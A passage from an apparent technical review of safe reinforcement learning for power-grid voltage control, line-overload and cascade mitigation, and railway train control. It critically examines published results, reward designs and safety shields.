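| 123 busbars, three-phase | 18.2 steps, 440 Mvar | 12.7 steps, 318 Mvar | 59.8 steps, 4,716 Mvar | 57% |
| 123 busbars, single-phase | 41.3 steps, 1,530 Mvar | 32.4 steps, 1,179 Mvar | 73.9 steps, 4,515 Mvar | About 63% |

The monotone policy restored the voltage in every test, and it was between a fifth and a third faster than the linear controller. In more than half of the tests, plain DDPG left at least one busbar outside its voltage band after 100 steps.

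When plain DDPG succeeded on the three-phase networks, it needed only five or six steps, less than half as many as the monotone policy. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the monotone restriction, which limits the curves a network can represent. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts only plain DDPG's successes, which may be the easier disturbances, but averages the monotone policy over all 500.

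Even a linear controller can make the voltage unstable if its response is too steep, so the limit on steepness matters for conventional equipment too. The simplest approach sets one limit for the whole network, based on the pattern of voltages that reacts most strongly to reactive power. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) optimised the limits instead, which allowed the policies a wider range of responses. This reduced the average loss by about 5% compared with a uniform limit, and by 18% compared with linear control.

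*Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes the monotone rule by requiring controllers that can exchange measurements to be monotone only as a group. A response that would be too risky for one controller alone may then be acceptable, because the others compensate. The method works with whatever communication links a network has. *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution* (2026) keeps control purely local and learns how strongly each controller should respond. *Power System CBFs* (2026) applies control barrier functions to power systems.

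### Learned load shedding in an emergency

The voltage on a transmission grid may stay low even after protection equipment has cleared a short circuit. Relays then disconnect customers in steps if the local voltage is below a set threshold. They act quickly but do not coordinate with relays at other substations, so they may disconnect more customers than necessary.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States trained policies to do this more selectively. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods, one based on constrained optimisation and one that adds a barrier term to the reward. Their *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) describes the second in more detail.

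The policy observes voltages and can disconnect up to 20% of the load at a busbar at any one time. Voltages must return to 0.8 of nominal within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, to 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. The ordinary reward has penalties for low voltage and for the amount of load disconnected. Vu and colleagues then subtract a multiple of

B = Σ 1 / (V − Vmin)²

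where Vmin is the limit at that moment and the sum covers the busbars. With a limit of 0.8, a voltage of 0.85 adds 400 to B, and a voltage of 0.81 adds 10,000. The penalty becomes infinite at the limit itself.

Training randomly changes the network's weights, simulates several faults with each change, and moves the weights towards the changes that gave the best results. Unlike the Lagrangian method, it does not require measuring breaches and updating a multiplier after each round. On the 39-bus grid, Vu and colleagues found that the policy adapted better to faults outside its training set than one trained without the barrier term.

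They also argue that the policy will "almost surely" not break the voltage limits, because maximising the reward rules out an infinite penalty. This doesn't follow when the simulation advances in steps, since the voltage can jump across the limit without landing exactly on it. The formula then penalises larger violations less. A voltage of 0.79 gets a penalty of 10,000, the same as 0.81, but a voltage of 0.75 gets only 400.

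A voltage can also end up below the limit because the limit itself rises, from 0.8 to 0.9, half a second after the fault clears. A busbar at 0.85 is 0.05 above the limit just before the rise and 0.05 below it just after, so its barrier penalty is 400 both times, even though it has just broken the limit. The ordinary reward still penalises low voltage, so training still discourages it. Despite its name, the barrier term is a penalty applied during training. Unlike a control barrier function, it does not limit how fast the margin can shrink or block an action once the policy is in use.

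This is also the only task in this section close to the work of protection relays. A grid company could keep the existing relays as a backup with a slightly longer delay, so they would still disconnect customers if the policy disconnected too few. More recently, *Make Safe Decisions in Power System* (2024) used safe reinforcement learning to prepare emergency voltage decisions in advance.

### When the grid differs from the model

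Errors in line data do not affect the voltage condition's requirement to push against the deviation, which works for any positive reactance, but they can lead engineers to exceed its limit on steepness. If engineers choose k = 1.6 from their records but the reactance is really 30% higher, the true value of k is 2.08 and the oscillations grow. Switching a line can have the same effect because it changes X. *Online learning for robust voltage control under uncertain grid topology* (2023) deals with the case where the controller does not know the layout for certain.

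Feng and colleagues consider the steepness limit easy to meet, because inverters typically update thousands of times a second and ΔT is therefore tiny. Their model has no delay, though. If the controller acts on a measurement that is m steps old, the single-busbar equation is stable only for

k < 2 cos(mπ / (2m + 1))

Without delay, this gives the familiar limit of 2. A delay of one step lowers it to 1, and a delay of ten steps lowers it to about 0.15. For an inverter that updates 1,000 times a second, ten steps take ten milliseconds. If the measurement takes a second to arrive, the limit is about 0.0016, so fast updates don't help when the data is old. *Real-time Decentralized and Robust Voltage Control in Distribution Networks* (2016) includes delays in its stability proof for a controller that does not learn. A similar proof for monotone networks would make their guarantee much more useful.

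Saturated equipment is a more basic problem for voltage control. The theorem assumes a response that can grow without limit, but an inverter rated at 100 kVA that is producing 95 kW of solar power can supply or absorb only about 31 kvar of reactive power, compared with 60 kvar at 80 kW. Its reactive power capacity is therefore smallest on sunny afternoons, when the voltage is most likely to be too high. If all the inverters reach their limits, the voltage may stay outside its band indefinitely.

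The frequency theorem allows for saturation, but guarantees only that the frequency settles at some value. Suppose again that the grid loses 1.5 GW and its batteries can supply 1 GW. If other generators and loads respond with 0.4 GW per hertz, the frequency must fall by 1.25 Hz before they cover the remaining 0.5 GW. The grid is stable in the mathematical sense at 48.75 Hz, but automatic load shedding has already disconnected customers.

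Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee covers only busbars with a controller. A customer between two controlled busbars could still have a voltage outside the band.

None of these theorems covers generators that disconnect themselves. Suppose several neighbouring solar plants each lower the local voltage by 1% of nominal by absorbing reactive power. The voltage is at 109.5%, and their protection trips at 110%. If one plant disconnects for an unrelated reason, the voltage rises to 110.5% and the rest trip too, much as generators did in Spain in 2025. Every policy was correctly lowering the voltage until its plant disconnected. The proofs assume that the controllers stay connected while the voltage recovers, and they do not limit how high the voltage goes in the meantime. A barrier function could set such a limit, for example at 107%, but only if the plants could still absorb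 enough reactive power to keep the voltage below it after one of them disconnected.

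## Relieving overloaded lines and stopping a power cascade

Most research on learned control of transmission grids concerns slight overloads, which leave enough time to choose between a topology action and redispatch.

Suppose a power plant at substation A supplies 150 MW to a town at substation C. One line runs directly from A to C, and two more lines form a second route through substation B. If the three lines are electrically alike, the direct line carries 100 MW and the route through B carries 50 MW. The line from B to C has a limit of 40 MW, so its loading is 1.25. Switching off the line from A to B removes the overload by sending all 150 MW down the direct line, which has a limit of 160 MW. Alternatively, a generator near the town could produce 30 MW more and the plant at A 30 MW less, which would reduce the flow through B to 40 MW. If the local generator's power costs €40 per MWh more,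 this redispatch costs an extra €1,200 an hour, while switching costs almost nothing. Neither remedy provides N-1 security, because the route through B could not supply the town alone if the direct line failed.

Redispatch is the easier of the two to calculate. A small change in a generator's output causes a small change in every flow, so an optimiser can improve a solution step by step. Topology actions are all-or-nothing, and two similar ones can have opposite effects. They are also very numerous. For a substation with two busbars, van der Sar and colleagues give the number of possible configurations as

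2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵏ − 1)

where n is the number of connected elements and k is how many of them are generators, loads or batteries. The first term places each element on either busbar and counts mirror images once. The second removes configurations that leave generators or customers on a busbar with no line. Three lines, one generator and one load give 13 configurations, and 17 elements give about 65,000. In total there are 66,810 busbar actions on the 36-substation test grid but only 58 useful line disconnections. (Counts differ slightly between papers, probably because of different Grid2Op versions.)

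Conventional optimisation methods simplify the problem by considering only a few substations, ignoring voltage, or treating each moment in isolation. The competitions tested whether reinforcement learning could do better.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The L2RPN competitions became harder over time, as the history by van der Sar and colleagues shows.

| Competition | Substations | New difficulty | Winning design |
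|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | One month of control with topology actions only | Two winners: one trained under gradually stricter line limits, the other simulated its highest-ranked actions |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance, about 65,000 actions | Policy that values the grid's layout just after an action, plus automatic reconnection of lines |
| Later in 2020 | 36 and 118 | Line attacks on the smaller grid, more renewables on the larger; redispatch allowed | Learned ranking, simulation of the best candidates, return to the original topology in safe periods |
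| 2021 | 36 | Alarms to call for human help | Learned ranking, with redispatch and line disconnection in emergencies |
| 2022 | 118 | 40% wind and solar power, batteries | Tree search over 2,000 topology actions, with a separate redispatch controller |
| 2023 | 118 | Same task as 2022 | PPO after imitation learning, with an optimiser for redispatch |

Most teams began by shortening the list of actions. The runner-up in the late 2020 competition on the 36-substation grid wrote a program that tried every action during simulated overloads and recorded the ones it chose. This left 208 actions, or 0.3% of the total. The team then trained a neural network to imitate a search over the short list and refined the network with PPO. The 2023 winners extended this approach with programs that looked for the best response to a line attack and for actions that would prepare the grid for one.

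A short list may leave out the one action that an unusual fault requires, so in 2021 one team kept the full list. It searched the list with AlphaZero, which explores sequences of actions and uses a neural network to decide which are worth simulating. The team came third. A year later it cut the list to 2,000 actions, added redispatch and won, though the results do not separate the effects of the two changes.

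One of the 2019 winners also introduced an activation threshold, which works like RL2Grid's idle rule, so the policy does not have to learn how to behave on a safe grid. Almost all later teams adopted it, with an average threshold of 0.93.

When line loading is above the threshold, the policy typically ranks the possible actions, and a simulator tests the top few. The controller then carries out the one that gives the lowest maximum loading. In 2022 and 2023, the leading teams used redispatch only when topology actions were not enough, and several used a conventional optimiser to calculate it.

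The 2021 competition also rewarded controllers for raising an alarm in time before a failure, and scored them higher if they named the right part of the grid. A limit on the number of alarms discouraged constant use.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) returns to the AlphaZero approach, and *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) covers topology actions and redispatch together. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) compares ways of representing the grid for a neural network.

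### How much learning adds

Controllers that did not learn came close to winning several times. An expert system that simulated 200 topology actions came second on the 118-substation grid in 2020. In 2021, a greedy search came second. It simulated every action on its list and picked the one with the lowest maximum loading. Searches without learning came second and third in 2022. The second-placed team had also tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its search. The third-placed team combined 1,000 randomly chosen line-switching actions with redispatch and used no busbar actions.

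Van der Sar and colleagues then compared the approaches on a 14-substation grid, with and without an opponent that disconnects lines. Each PPO result is an average over five training runs.

| Controller | Survival without attacks | Survival with attacks | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 20.9% | 1.9% | Under 0.1 ms |
| Greedy search | 100% | 9.0% | About 370 ms |
| PPO trained without attacks | 87.3% | 4.7% | About 2 ms |
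| PPO trained with attacks | 57.9% | 5.7% | About 2 ms |

Greedy search survived longest in both settings, but under attack it lasted only about two and a half days of a month. It is also slow. It took 370 ms to test 133 actions, and at that rate it would need more than three minutes to test the 72,957 busbar actions of the 2022 competition grid. The actual time would be longer because each simulation of a larger grid takes longer. A policy that reliably ranks good actions near the top would save most of this time.

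In the imitation-learning experiments described earlier, greedy search and reinforcement learning performed almost the same on the 118-substation grid, but agents trained by imitation survived longer than either. This makes the evidence for learning better than the small-grid comparison suggests, though much of it comes from copying simulated results rather than from trial and error.

Simple settings also had a large effect on PPO. Raising the activation threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increased survival when there were no attacks from 87% to 97%, while a threshold of 0.8 reduced it to 45%. When the policy observed only line loadings, it survived 96% of the time. The choice among six reward functions mattered much less, with survival between 84% and 89%.

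A threshold of 0.99 suits a simulator that does not require N-1 security. On a real grid, operators often have to act much earlier, as with the two parallel lines in the first section.

The best list of actions also depended on the kind of disturbance. Under attack, greedy search limited to nine actions chosen for robust layouts survived 9.9% of the time, slightly longer than with the full list. Without attacks, the same limit cut its survival from 100% to 52%.

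Greedy search looks only one step ahead, but reaching a better layout may take several actions. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2024 controller that collected layouts known to be safe after a disturbance, then worked towards one of them step by step. On the 118-substation grid, this raised average survival from 1,160 to 1,436 steps.

### Using physics to guide exploration

Most policies in the competitions changed busbar connections and left line switching to fixed rules. Dwivedi and colleagues instead trained a DQN policy to switch lines, including healthy ones, and used outage distribution factors to choose which actions the policy tried.

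On the 36-substation grid, the policy acts when a line reaches 95% of its limit. During exploration, the training algorithm lists the lines whose removal would bring the most heavily loaded line within its limit without overloading another. It adds the disconnected lines that are ready to return to service, estimates the reward for each option and tries the best one. After switching a line, the policy must wait 15 minutes before switching it again. A line that has tripped from overload stays out for an hour.

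Episodes last up to 8,062 steps, or 28 days. The percentages below are calculated from the survival times in the paper.

| Controller | 36 substations: steps survived | Compared with doing nothing | 118 substations: steps survived | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 4,734 | – | 4,372 | – |
| Reconnecting lines only | 4,744 | +0.2% | 2,814 | −35.6% |
| Mathematical optimisation of line switching | 4,063 | −14.2% | 4,004 | −8.4% |
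| Reinforcement learning, random exploration | 5,929 | +25.2% | 4,813 | +10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, guided exploration | 6,657 | +40.6% | 5,767 | +31.9% |

The paper reports a 25.2% gain for guided exploration over the baselines on the smaller grid, but that figure matches the gain of random exploration over doing nothing. Guided exploration gained 40.6% over doing nothing and 12.3% over random exploration. The 12.3% gain better measures what the physics added, and it amounts to about two and a half more days of operation. On the larger grid, guided exploration gained 19.8% over random exploration.

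Dwivedi and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for switching. With the largest penalty, the policy trained by random exploration survived 4,916 steps and the guided policy survived 6,761. On a stressed grid, the guided policy did nothing in 47% of its decisions, compared with 2% when switching carried no penalty. It also survived slightly longer than the guided policy trained without a penalty, so much of that policy's switching was probably unnecessary.

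The reward may have encouraged that switching. Before any penalty, the reward is the sum of 1 − ρ² over all lines, where ρ is the line loading. A disconnected line has zero loading, so it contributes the maximum of 1. Without the penalty, 91% of the guided policy's decisions on a stressed grid were to disconnect a line. The test for new overloads covers only the grid's current state, so the remaining lines might not withstand another failure.

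Reconnecting lines is not always safer. In tests by van der Sar and colleagues, automatic reconnection roughly doubled PPO's survival under attack, but on the 118-substation grid, the reconnecting controller failed much sooner than one that did nothing. An important difference is that van der Sar and colleagues reconnected a line only if a simulation showed an improvement, while the other controller always reconnected the best available line, even if waiting would have been better.

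Dwivedi and colleagues planned to extend their method to busbar actions, which have similar distribution factors. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) is a more recent attempt to combine grid physics with learned topology control.

### Acting after a cascade has begun

Containing a cascade differs from preventing an overload because the first failures may already have split the grid into islands. In *Mitigating Multi-Stage Cascading Failure by Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and Liu (2019) considered disasters that strike several times, such as a storm that brings down a second line after the grid has settled from the loss of the first. They called each strike and its consequences a stage.

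Zhu and Liu's policy chose line limits between 0.8 and 1.25 times a reference value, which an optimiser then used for redispatch and, if necessary, load shedding. Strict limits leave spare capacity for the next failure but may make the optimiser's problem impossible to solve, while loose limits allow heavily loaded lines that may trip in the next stage. On a modified 118-busbar grid, two versions of the policy avoided collapse in 74.5% and 77.25% of 400 episodes. They did not test a fixed limit, so the results don't show whether learning helped.

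Meng and colleagues removed the optimiser and let the policy set each generator's output as a share of its capacity. In their model, a disaster removes a line, overloaded lines trip, and the simulator finds any islands that have formed. It discards islands that cannot supply their own demand and carries the rest into the next stage, up to three. They trained the policy with DDPG for 300 episodes and then tested it on another 1,000. The table shows the share of episodes that each controller won.

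| Generator output | 14-busbar grid | 118-busbar grid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Random | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Always full | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| Always half | 85.6% | 97.0% |

The policy did well on both grids, whereas the best fixed setting was full output on one and half output on the other. But a grid company needs a controller for its own grid, and on each grid the policy's advantage over the better fixed setting was small. It was 0.8 percentage points on the 118-busbar grid. If the researchers also tested the fixed settings on 1,000 episodes, chance could easily produce a difference this large. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that most of the policy's actions were similar, so it may have learned little more than a good fixed setting. They did not compare it with ordinary redispatch, which would have been a much stronger test.

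A win also doesn't guarantee that every customer kept power. The reward for winning is 2,000 × s^1.7, where s is the share of demand still supplied. A win with half the demand supplied would earn about 616, but it would count the same as any other win in the win rate.

*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions made between successive waves of failures. An influence graph records how strongly the outage of one component affects the chance of losing another. Earlier influence graphs used only the latest wave, but Zhou and colleagues include all previous outages and the current line loadings. After each wave, the policy can disconnect one line or do nothing.

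In their simulator, an overloaded line with loading ρ trips with probability

β = 2(ρ − 1) for 1 ≤ ρ < 1.5

and always trips at 1.5 or above. A line at 1.2 therefore has a 40% chance of tripping in each wave. The simulator balances generation and demand in each island, by load shedding if necessary, and recalculates the flows. Training starts from a policy that nearly always does nothing, so the policy does not have to unlearn a large number of harmful disconnections. A mask excludes lines that are already out of service.

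Zhou and colleagues tested the policy on 14- and 118-busbar grids, with 1,000 random cascades on each, and compared it only with cascades without intervention. On the larger grid, where each cascade began with the loss of two to four lines, the policy clearly reduced the number of waves and line outages but reduced load shedding only slightly. They report these results as curves rather than single figures. Doing nothing was the policy's most frequent action, and most of its disconnections involved a small group of lines.

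The reward explains the weak effect on customers. Each further wave carries a penalty of 1, and each line outage a penalty of almost 1. The penalty for load shedding is the share of remaining demand lost, so disconnecting a fifth of customers adds a penalty of only 0.2. A policy would score better by disconnecting that fifth than by letting two more lines trip in another wave, even if no customer would have lost power in that wave. A grid company would probably want the opposite, and could get it by giving load shedding a much larger weight.

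### What survival time measures

Survival time is easy to understand and lets researchers compare policies trained with different rewards, but it depends heavily on the test. A controller that did nothing survived 54% of an episode on the 118-substation grid in the experiments by Dwivedi and colleagues, but a median of only 11% in the imitation-learning study, which used another version of the grid. Survival times are therefore useful mainly for comparing controllers on exactly the same episodes.

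Survival time also doesn't measure how many customers lose power. In Grid2Op, an episode ends when any load is disconnected, so survival time is the same whether one village or the whole grid loses power at that step. This also means a controller cannot disconnect a small load to save the rest. The official L2RPN score also includes operating costs, energy losses and blackout costs. It is 0 for doing nothing, 80 for safely completing a scenario and 100 for also minimising energy losses. The scores of about 44 in the imitation-learning study are therefore only a little over halfway between doing nothing and keeping the grid running.

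*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists thermal limits, voltage limits and N-1 security as the constraints on a transmission grid. Survival time in these tests mainly reflects thermal limits, so a grid with every line at 98% of its limit gets a full score if no line fails.

The results also depend on how the simulator represents protection. In Grid2Op, a line with a loading of 1.1 normally stays in service for two more steps. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, the same line has a 20% chance of tripping in each wave, and in the model by Meng and colleagues, it trips within the same stage. A policy that learned to wait in Grid2Op could lose the line immediately in another simulator. None of the three models covers relays that trip by mistake or generators that disconnect because of high voltage.

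Finally, these simulators pause until the policy chooses an action. Zhou and colleagues cite records in which 10 to 20 minutes typically pass between waves of outages, which is enough time to run a policy and check its choice with a power-flow calculation. On the Swiss railway grid in 2005, a policy that acts between waves could have helped only in the north, because the south shut down within seconds.

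## Signalling, speed control and the distance between trains

Most of the grid policies above have minutes to act, while a train driver has seconds. Railways compensate with interlocking and automatic train protection, which work the same way whether a person or a learned policy is driving.

### How an interlocking locks a route

When a train approaches a junction, a traffic controller or a rescheduling policy might request the route onto the branch line. If the track is free and no other route conflicts, the interlocking moves the points and waits for sensors to confirm that the rails are fully across and locked. It usually also sets points on neighbouring tracks so that a runaway wagon can't run into the side of the train. Many railways also reserve a short stretch beyond the next signal in case the train brakes slightly too late. The interlocking clears the signal only after these steps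 are complete.

The points now have to stay where they are, even if the traffic controller cancels the route, because a train 800 m from the signal at 40 m/s (144 km/h) can't stop before reaching it. After a cancellation, the interlocking sets the signal to stop but keeps the points locked until the train has passed or has had enough time to stop, about a minute at this speed. As a train runs through the junction, the interlocking releases each section behind it for other routes.

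A policy that kept requesting and cancelling routes could not cause a collision this way, but it could block the junction for a minute each time.

### Checking speed against a movement authority

On lines with Level 2 of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a trackside computer receives the locked routes from the interlocking and sends each train a movement authority by radio. Transponders between the rails give the train its exact position, and on-board sensors measure how far it has travelled since the last transponder. The measurement error grows with distance, so the on-board computer assumes the train is as far forward as the error allows.

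The computer then works backwards from the end of the authority to find the highest safe speed at every point. The real calculation includes gradients and the time the brakes take to build up force, but a simple version is

stopping distance = v × t + v²/(2b)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and b is the braking rate. At 40 m/s, with a delay of 2 seconds and a rate of 0.7 m/s², the train needs 80 + 1,143 = 1,223 m. With 500 m left, its speed must be no more than about 25 m/s. The computer warns the driver before it applies the brakes.

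Wet leaves or ice can reduce the wheels' grip. If the train can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1,680 m to stop. A shield that assumes 0.7 m/s² allows 457 m too little, and the train passes the end of its authority at about 21 m/s (77 km/h). Assuming 0.5 m/s² all year would prevent this but would lengthen the gaps between trains on dry days too. ETCS can switch to a lower braking rate when the driver or the trackside equipment reports slippery rails, but this helps only if the report comes before the train reaches the slippery section.

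Simplified models cause smaller errors of the same kind. In *Railway Virtual Coupling*, a survey of controllers for closely spaced trains, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023) found that very few models include the energy stored in spinning wheels and motors. If these parts add 8% to a train's effective mass, the same brake force slows the train at 0.65 m/s² instead of 0.7, and it needs another 91 m to stop.

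### What each system assumes about the train ahead

Fixed block signalling only detects which section a train occupies, so the train behind must be able to stop before that section begins. Moving block uses positions reported by the trains, and the authority ends just behind the last reported position of the train ahead. This still treats the train ahead as if it were standing still. Virtual coupling also takes account of its speed, because a moving train needs some distance to stop. Wu and colleagues give the gap as

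gap = margin + v²/(2b) − v(ahead)²/(2b)

When both trains travel at the same speed and brake at the same rate, the last two terms cancel. The values in the table are for 200 m trains at 40 m/s that brake at 0.7 m/s² after a 2-second delay. They include no safety margin beyond the reaction distance.

| System | Assumption about the train ahead | Gap needed | Time between trains |
|---|---|---|---|
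| Fixed block, 1 km sections | It could be anywhere in its section | Up to 2,223 m | 61 s |
| Moving block | It could be standing still | 1,223 m | 36 s |
| Virtual coupling | It brakes no harder than its known rate | 80 m | 7 s |

The 80 m gap depends heavily on how hard the trains can brake. If the train ahead can brake at 1.0 m/s², it stops in 800 m, and the gap has to be 423 m.

Slippery rails are also more dangerous with virtual coupling. For example, the train ahead might brake at 0.7 m/s² while the one behind manages only 0.5 m/s². Under moving block, the train ahead travels 1,143 m while it stops, so the second train has 2,366 m available and needs only 1,680 m. Under virtual coupling, the second train has only 1,223 m, so it hits the first after about 24 seconds, at a relative speed of 6 m/s. The extra distance under moving block protects against many errors that nobody predicted,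 and against a train ahead that derails and stops far faster than its brakes could stop it, although it looks wasteful in normal running.

Junctions remove much of the advantage of virtual coupling. If two coupled trains take different branches, the points have to move between them, and the second train must be able to stop before the points until the interlocking confirms that the points are locked. If moving the points and confirming the lock takes 10 seconds, the gap at the junction must be about 1,620 m.

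Some railways already use moving block. Virtual coupling goes back to the late 1990s, and Wu and colleagues date its first tests, on low-speed trams, to 2019. *A learning model predictive control for virtual coupling in railroads* (Vaquero-Serrano, Borrelli and Felez, 2025) reports that later trials reached 60 and 80 km/h.

### Learning to drive between stations

Zhao (2023), in *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, trained policies to drive metro trains in a simulation of Line 17 in Chengdu, China. The state consists of the train's position, speed and time since departure. The action is a number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full traction). The reward falls with energy use, deviation from the schedule and abrupt changes in acceleration, and rises with energy recovered by braking.

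The shield uses the method of Alshiekh and colleagues to enforce speed limits. In an example with a limit of 120 km/h, the speed must stay between 1 and 119 km/h, and the train must coast before it changes from traction to braking. Taken literally, these rules would prevent the train from stopping at a station and would delay emergency braking. The state also has no information about a train ahead or the end of a movement authority, so train protection would still have to check both.

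When the shield rejects an action, a search simulates the safe alternatives a few steps ahead and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A second neural network learns to imitate the best complete runs, so that it needs fewer corrections. Zhao tested versions based on SAC and DDPG on eight sections of line in both directions. The table gives the range of the average number of interventions per run across the 16 cases, and the sum of the average running times.

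| Result after training | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Overspeeding | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions with the shield alone | 18–104 | 19–136 |
| Interventions with the full method | 0–0.34 | 0.2–27 |
| Total running time (operating plan: 2,309 s) | 2,537 s | 2,540 s |

The full method nearly eliminated interventions in the SAC version, which suggests that the policy had learned the limits itself. However, both versions were about 10% slower than the operating plan overall, and each was slower in 15 of the 16 cases. In one case, the SAC version took 136 seconds on average instead of the planned 86, which exceeded Zhao's 30-second margin.

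The energy results are hard to interpret. Only the simulated figures subtract the energy recovered by braking, and slower trains usually need less energy anyway. The real figures may also contain errors, since they are identical for three sections in each direction even though the planned running times on those sections range from 105 to 172 seconds.

A shield that enforces speed limits doesn't make a policy useful on another line. A DDPG policy that Zhao moved to a section where it had not trained took 1,147 seconds to complete a run planned for 276. A train running more than 14 minutes late would hold up every train behind it.

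An earlier method, Shield SARSA, planned energy-saving speed profiles for high-speed trains without exceeding speed limits. SARSA is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the value of each action using the next action the policy takes. Most other studies from that period had weaker protection. Of the eleven Zhao lists, four relied on a penalty, and two included a speed limit in the model but did not explain how the learning algorithm enforced it.

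### Learning to follow another train

More recent research applies learning to virtual coupling, where the policy also has to control the distance to another moving train. Vaquero-Serrano and colleagues list three reinforcement learning studies from 2024 and 2025, including one that coordinates high-speed trains with different characteristics. They use learning model predictive control instead. At each step, an optimiser plans the traction and braking forces for a short period ahead, applies the first and then plans again. The controller repeats the journey ten times and uses speeds from earlier runs to guide where each new plan should end.

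The study simulated two trains on a metro line, a regional line and a high-speed line, and compared the results with those of the same kind of controller without learning. The energy figures are per tonne-kilometre.

| Line | Following train learns: its energy | Its largest gap | Both trains learn: energy of both | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro | −7.8% | +0.9% | −5.5% | +0.1% |
| Regional | −10.6% | +10.6% | −6.4% | −9.5% |
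| High-speed | −1.1% | +10.0% | −0.7% | +9.9% |

Learning saved the most energy where trains often changed speed, and journey times stayed about the same. The metro and regional percentages are approximate because the calculation adds the figures for each section without weighting them by length. On the high-speed line, saving 1% of the energy increased the largest gap between trains by about 160 m, which works against the purpose of virtual coupling.

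The method's distance limits are soft, although the paper presents it as always satisfying its constraints. The optimiser can let the trains run too close together and incur a penalty. Suppose the trains should stand 10 m apart when stopped but need a gap of 100 m at their present speeds. In the published formula, keeping the 100 m gap carries a penalty of 81, because the controller also tries to keep the gap near 10 m. Narrowing the gap to 90 m lowers that penalty to 64 and adds only 1 for breaking the limit. The formula therefore rewards unsafe driving, unless the software uses weights that the paper leaves out.

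The results do not show whether this happened, because the tables give the largest gap between the trains and safety depends on the smallest. Vaquero-Serrano and colleagues attribute the wider gap on the high-speed line partly to a lower penalty for breaking the distance limit, which suggests that the controller without learning had been running the trains too close together.

The simulated trains followed the same equations that the controller uses to plan, so their brakes always responded as expected. The experiments therefore did not test slippery rails, which are the greatest danger when trains run this close together. A separate check would still have to take over if the gap fell below a hard limit.

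### Shields derived from machine-checked proofs

Such a check can come from a mathematical proof. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a train that must stop before the end of its movement authority. (This is a different Feng from the one who studied voltage control.) At each step, the policy can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A. It may accelerate only if

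x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where x is the train's position, e is the end of the authority and T is the longest time until the next decision. The test assumes that the train accelerates for the whole of T and then brakes. At 40 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 0.7 m/s² and T = 2 seconds, the train must be at least 1,282 m from the end.

The proof uses a simpler condition, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, meaning the train can still stop by e if it brakes now. Braking keeps this condition true, and so does any acceleration that passes the test, so if it is true at the start, it stays true for a journey of any length. Software called KeYmaera X checks every step of the proof. At each decision, this shield evaluates a single formula, whereas the shields in the earlier section on checking actions had to simulate the future again.

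The proof also works for moving block if the end of the authority only moves forward. If the control centre shortens an authority in an emergency, the train may already be too close to the new end to stop before it.

#### Learning the braking rate

A fixed value of B has to cover the worst brakes and the steepest slopes, which makes the shield very cautious. Feng and colleagues let the shield begin with cautious limits and tighten them as it collects measurements. In one design, the actual acceleration is

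a = θu + φ

where u is the acceleration the policy requests, and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield relies only on a braking rate of θ(low) × B − φ(high), using the lowest value of θ and the highest value of φ that are consistent with the measurements. Suppose B is 0.8 m/s². With initial limits of 0.75 for θ and 0.1 for φ, the guaranteed rate is 0.5 m/s². If measurements move these limits to 0.9 and 0.02, the rate rises to 0.7 m/s², and the stopping distance in the earlier example falls from 1,680 m to 1,223 m.

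This would be risky on slippery rails, because the design assumes that θ and φ never change and the shield only tightens limits. A train that had learned to rely on 0.7 m/s² on dry track would keep using that rate when it reached wet leaves, and would again be 457 m short. A design for real trains would have to let the limits loosen quickly.

Feng and colleagues did not test this design, and both of their train experiments use another shield, which learns the slope of the track. A downhill slope weakens braking, so without measurements the shield has to assume the steepest possible slope everywhere. It also assumes a maximum rate at which the slope can change, so a nearby measurement limits how steep the track can be at the train's position. Averaging several measurements reduces the sensor noise but includes places further away, where the slope may differ more.

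Each new limit has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts this chance from a total risk budget and stops updating the limits when the budget runs out. The learned part of the shield chooses when to update the limits and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without access to their values. Otherwise it could pick only the measurements that allowed the train to go faster.

In one experiment, a train repeatedly crossed the same hill. In the other, it had to reach a station quickly on tracks with varying slopes. Feng and colleagues tested this on both irregular and smoother tracks. A crash means the train overran its stopping point. The figures are averages over three training runs.

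| Experiment | Score: no shield | Score: fixed shield | Score: learning shield | Crashes without a shield: training | Crashes without a shield: testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Smoother tracks | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |

No crashes occurred with either shield, in training or in testing. On varied tracks, the learning shield recovered most of the performance lost with the fixed one. It added less than 2.5 milliseconds to each step. The experiments included only one train, with no signalling failures or changes in grip. The simulator also satisfies the assumptions of the proof, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

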